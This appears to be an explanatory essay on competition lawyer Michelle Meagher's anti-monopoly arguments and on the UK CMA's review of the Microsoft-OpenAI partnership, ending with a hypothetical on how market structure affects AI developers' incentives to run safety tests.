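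She added that regulators should bring cartel cases only against dominant companies, which is much less convincing. Ten small concrete suppliers may have no power separately, but if they agree on a price, they gain power together because builders have no other supplier to turn to.

The essay's most practical proposal is an anti-monopoly archive. Meagher knew of no such collection, and many useful texts were out of print or behind paywalls. She wanted students and future regulators to be able to find old experiments such as federal charters for companies. She also wanted judges to have wider training in antitrust, without corporate sponsorship.

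### Where she differs from other reformers

Meagher agrees with the Neo-Brandeisians that private power can threaten democracy even when prices are low. But she told Equitable Growth that the usual call for more competition is too simple. The project has used milder language than her book's title, and in an early post described its purpose as promoting "healthy forms of competition".

The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems, because either view would lead a regulator to block more mergers today. Meagher said markets were now so distorted that regulators should deal with power first, and might eventually return to thinking about competition.

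Meagher also thinks the movement neglected size and company law. In her ProMarket essay, she observed that Khan and Kanter had said little about bigness while in office, although many of their most important cases were against big companies. She regretted the failure of Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, which would have required very large American companies to obtain a federal charter and let employees elect part of the board.

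### The case for large companies

Large companies can have lower costs per customer. If a piece of software costs £100 million to write, one company with 10 million customers spends £10 per customer. Five companies that each write their own version for 2 million customers spend £50 per customer. A company may also be large because people like what it sells, and a limit on size would punish it even if it had harmed no one.

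The economics writer Noah Smith once supported stronger antitrust enforcement and still worries about corporate power, but he has lost faith in the American anti-monopoly movement. In the Noahpinion post *I'm kind of over the whole "Anti-monopoly" movement*, he argues that big businesses often charge less than small ones for the same goods, and that economists still disagree about how far mark-ups have risen. He also complains that leading campaigners, especially Lynn, blame monopoly for almost everything. He does not mention Meagher, and the last criticism applies less to her, because she has asked for research on whether monopoly worsens inequality and environmental damage.

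Smith's best example of a harmful intervention is the blocking of a merger between two American airlines, JetBlue and Spirit. The Biden administration sued to stop the merger, and a judge ruled against it in 2024, partly to protect Spirit's low fares. Spirit later went out of business, eliminating 17,000 jobs. Nobody can know how many jobs or routes the merger would have saved. But a judge at least examined the evidence, whereas a ban on all big mergers would give a failing company no chance to argue that a sale was its best hope.

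Meagher does not say in her essay how large a company should be allowed to become, or what should happen when its permitted lifespan ends. If its owners could move the assets into a new company, the limit would achieve little. If they had to sell everything, lenders might refuse to finance a power station that would take 40 years to pay for itself.

Companies could also move abroad, just as Standard Oil moved to New Jersey. The European Union's Digital Markets Act avoids this problem by imposing duties on the largest digital platforms that serve Europeans, wherever the companies are registered. Meagher praises the Act for using size to trigger these duties, but regrets that it makes breakups a last resort. A size limit that worked the same way would be much harder to escape than the old state charters, because a company would have to give up its European customers to avoid it.

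## From Big Tech to AI: her part in the market power debate

Meagher published her book two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and no article, interview or talk in which she discusses AI has been found. In her 2025 ProMarket essay, *The Neo-Brandeisian Movement Must Build an Informational Infrastructure*, she wrote that a democracy cannot tolerate billionaires and technology companies controlling newspapers or social media in league with the government, but she did not mention AI. She also did not mention it in *Drei Antworten von Michelle Meagher*, an undated interview with the German foundation Schöpflin Stiftung, where she described monopoly as the power to structure societies.

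Two reports by other people do credit her. The Open Markets Institute, the American anti-monopoly group led by Barry Lynn, thanked her in its 2023 report on AI. She is also one of at least 20 contributors to LobbyControl's *Beyond Big Tech White Paper*, a 2024 plan for a less concentrated digital economy. The list of contributors describes her as a "competition lawyer and author" and names Shaxson as the contributor from the Balanced Economy Project, so she probably contributed as an individual. The credits don't show which passages she influenced or whether she agrees with every claim.

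The Balanced Economy Project has said much more. In 2024 it backed two submissions to the CMA about AI. Meagher was still a director, but neither document names her, so their arguments are best read as the project's. After she left the board, the project criticised the European Commission for not fully investigating the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps customers share AI chips between tasks. It also responded to a British consultation on copyright and AI.

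### The Microsoft and OpenAI submission

Training and running a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres, and few companies can supply them. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its only supplier of this computing power, or compute. It invested another $10 billion in January 2023.

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him, and it then offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. Most of the staff threatened to leave. By 21 November OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back and replace most of the board. On 8 December the CMA invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI.

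Seven organisations, including the Balanced Economy Project, the Open Markets Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, responded jointly to the CMA's merger inquiry in January 2024. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19, which also signed, published the response as *Submission to CMA on Microsoft-OpenAI “partnership” merger inquiry* (2024). The signatories argued that Microsoft had gained much of what it would have got by buying OpenAI. As OpenAI's only cloud provider, Microsoft could keep rival clouds from doing business with OpenAI. It also seemed to have privileged access to OpenAI's technology, which it could put into Office, Bing and its other products. The signatories thought the events of November 2023 showed that OpenAI was independent only in name.

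The signatories predicted higher prices, less choice and less innovation, with a handful of companies taking most of the gains from AI. They said Microsoft might steer OpenAI's research away from what it would have done with other backers, or make it harder for other companies to build products on OpenAI's models. They also raised the possibility of a "reverse killer acquisition". In a killer acquisition, a company buys a rival and shuts down the rival's product. In the reverse kind, the company abandons its own product because it can now use the rival's. The signatories asked the CMA to find out which in-house AI products Microsoft had dropped since the partnership began, and gave the voice assistant Cortana as an example.

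The project's post about the submission, *Civil society calls on the UK’s CMA to investigate the Microsoft-OpenAI monopolisation gambit*, was closer to Meagher's usual argument. It warned that AI was "rapidly tipping towards monopoly" and that monopolies hold political as well as economic power, which makes them harder to regulate.

The signatories had to rely on public statements and press reports. Many of their 22 questions to the CMA were about basic facts, such as whether Microsoft had an exclusive licence and when it would end. They were nevertheless certain that Microsoft "ultimately pulls the strings" at OpenAI, a stronger claim than their evidence could support.

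In May 2024 the project backed a second submission, about Microsoft's deals with the AI developers Mistral and Inflection and Amazon's deal with Anthropic. According to *CMA’s invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024), also published by ARTICLE 19, the other groups wanted formal status as interested parties, but the project did not and signed as "supporting". The project's post, *Civil society submission to the UK’s CMA on dangerous AI partnerships*, slightly overstates its part by calling it a co-signatory. The groups' best example was Inflection. Its chief executive and most of its staff had moved to Microsoft, which also agreed to pay $620 million to license Inflection's models. The CMA later treated that deal as a merger but cleared it, and decided that the other two deals did not qualify for a merger review.

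### Material influence and de facto control

British merger law recognises three levels of control. A company has material influence if it can affect another company's policy, for example by vetoing some of its plans. It has de facto control if it can decide the policy, even without a majority of the votes. The highest level is legal control, which usually comes from owning most of the voting shares. The CMA can review a deal that gives a company any of these levels of control over another, or moves it from one level to a higher one.

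Suppose a small publisher prints all its books on a newspaper's presses. The newspaper has influence over the publisher if it can delay a book it dislikes, and control if it can choose which books the publisher brings out and what they cost.

In its decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, which Microsoft accepted. The CMA had not investigated in 2019 because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain. It normally has only four months to act after a merger takes place or its main facts become known, so by late 2023 it could no longer review that first step and had to ask whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

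The CMA read the companies' internal documents and found that Microsoft had played a smaller part in the events of November 2023 than the signatories believed. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal and very little direct contact with the board afterwards. OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the petition for his return. Altman might not have got his job back without Microsoft's support, but the CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced events rather than driven them.

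The evidence about computing power fitted the submission better. The CMA found that Microsoft could use its control of OpenAI's computing power to put significant pressure on OpenAI. The arrangement had also made it harder for OpenAI to work with some businesses that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI discussed working with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product, but the collaboration did not go ahead.

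But OpenAI had also acted against Microsoft's interests by finding new investors, making commercial deals with other companies and obtaining computing power elsewhere. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity but kept a right of first refusal on new computing capacity, meaning that OpenAI had to offer it the business before going to anyone else. Microsoft also remained the only host for OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products.

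The CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its commercial policy. Because Microsoft's influence had not risen to control, the CMA had no power to review the partnership as a merger. It therefore did not assess whether the partnership reduced competition, and it stated that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

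The signatories were therefore right about Microsoft's hold over OpenAI's computing but wrong about who ran the company. The case also exposed a gap in the law. A large company can gain influence over a start-up that is still too small to interest a regulator, then greatly increase that influence without reaching the next legal threshold. Microsoft's investment grew this way from $1 billion to more than $13 billion.

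The slow process probably helped Microsoft too. The CMA's official case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), dates the inquiry's formal start to 4 March 2025, one day before the decision and almost 15 months after the call for comments. By then the companies had changed their terms, and the CMA was judging the partnership as it then stood. They may have made the changes partly to satisfy regulators, but OpenAI's rapidly growing need for computing power is a simpler explanation.

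Meagher is not known to have commented on the case, but it fits a complaint she made to the Schöpflin Stiftung. She said that open-ended investigations into "competition", "efficiency" or "power" would inevitably fail to challenge monopolies, and that regulators needed bright-line rules instead. The CMA said there was no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control. A bright-line rule might, for example, forbid the largest cloud companies from becoming an AI developer's only supplier. A regulator could apply it in weeks, but it would also block an exclusive deal that a young company needed to get started.

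### The case for the partnership

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, thinks OpenAI needed such a deal. In its December 2023 *Comments to the UK’s Competition and Markets Authority on Microsoft’s Partnership With OpenAI*, it argued that OpenAI's models probably would not exist in their current form without Microsoft's money and computing power, and that Microsoft had brought AI to many more people by adding it to products they already used.

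ITIF told the CMA that the two companies were still separate, because Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, which had dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft. It also saw no harm to competition, because developers could use OpenAI's models without going through Microsoft, Microsoft's cloud offered rival models such as Meta's Llama 2, and Google, Amazon, Anthropic and others were building their own models. ITIF warned that intervention would discourage useful partnerships throughout the technology industry.

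Both sides used Microsoft's earlier failures in AI as evidence. The May submission quoted a 2019 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer worried that the company was years behind its competitors, and concluded that Microsoft was paying to avoid competition it was losing. ITIF concluded that the partnership had removed no competition because Microsoft had no comparable product to give up. ITIF's argument is more convincing for 2019 but weaker for later years, when Microsoft had the money and staff to try again and less reason to do so.

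ITIF's strongest point is that OpenAI needed a great deal of computing power from somebody, but that does not show that it needed an exclusive supplier for years. The CMA's evidence about other clouds suggests that exclusivity had a downside. ITIF, like the signatories, was working from press reports.

Teodora Groza, a competition scholar who works with Stanford's CodeX centre, took a position between the two. In *AI Partnerships Beyond Control*, written within two weeks of the decision, she agreed that Microsoft did not control OpenAI but thought merger law was the wrong main tool. The CMA had counted 90 partnerships between AI developers and Big Tech companies or Nvidia, and Groza was more concerned about the combined effect of such deals than about any single one. She pointed out that biotechnology companies had formed similar networks in the 1990s and the better-connected ones grew faster.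 In her view, partnerships would cause little concern if they were non-exclusive and open to any start-up.

Groza also wrote that competition law has no meaningful tool for collaborations that are neither mergers nor cartels. This is an overstatement for Britain, where the Competition Act 1998 prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including some between a supplier and its customer. The May submission had asked the CMA to use that law. A regulator could have challenged the exclusive terms without proving that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, but it would have had to show that the terms harmed competition.

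### The prediction in late 2026

The January signatories wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic might have grown to threaten Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but that AI was not on that path. So far, they have been wrong about this. By December 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so two of the three leading developers were independent companies. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese and only some months behind. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* makes the sceptics' case that investigators have found little sign of lasting market power or proven harm.

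The signatories' fears about computing power have held up better. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, but OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. In *AI & Market Power*, researchers funded by the European AI & Society Fund found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google control the cloud layer and dominate the distribution of models. SOMO, where Meagher is a fellow, has reached a similar view, though she has not put her name to it. SOMO's example, reported by Euronews (2025), is the European Parliament, which could only consider models available through Amazon's cloud when it chose Anthropic's Claude for its archives. A policy brief by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes a "mixed picture", with lively competition in models but a risk that large companies become entrenched in hardware and data.

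The Google search case also supports both sides. The May submission used it to warn that an established monopoly is very hard to undo. In September 2025 an American judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. But he also banned exclusive contracts for Google's Gemini assistant, so that Google could not protect its position in AI as it had in search. This may matter more as people use AI agents, which can shop or book travel for them. An agent works through a browser, a phone and the user's accounts, and the companies that provide these could favour their own agents.

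### Applying Meagher's argument to AI

Meagher argued in 2020 that companies can still compete by pushing costs onto other people in a market with too little competition to threaten its biggest companies. She is not known to have applied this argument to AI, but one could infer from it that a few companies could control the chips and data centres while the developers who depend on them raced to release new models. In her 2025 essay, Meagher called market power and negative externalities the two cardinal market failures, and complained that the debate about climate change had never properly connected them, a complaint that could also apply to AI.

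Suppose three AI developers rent computers from one cloud company, which collects its rent whichever developer wins. A developer that spends a month on safety tests loses £50 million in sales to the other two. Skipping the tests adds a 1% chance of an accident that would do £10 billion of harm to outsiders, an expected cost of £100 million. Each developer is tempted to skip the tests because it would bear the £50 million loss itself, while the larger expected cost would fall on other people.

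Splitting the cloud company in two might reduce the rent, but each developer would still save £50 million by skipping the tests. Cheaper computing might even bring more developers into the race. A law requiring all three developers to run the tests would work better, since none would then lose sales by waiting.

Meagher usually replies that powerful companies weaken the laws meant to restrain them, and this argument is somewhat persuasive here. The cloud company has a reason to lobby against the tests, because a month's delay could reduce its sales of computing power. Limiting its size might make the law easier to pass and enforce. But a regulator could check the developers more easily if they all used one cloud company, because the regulator would only have to make that company refuse to run untested models.
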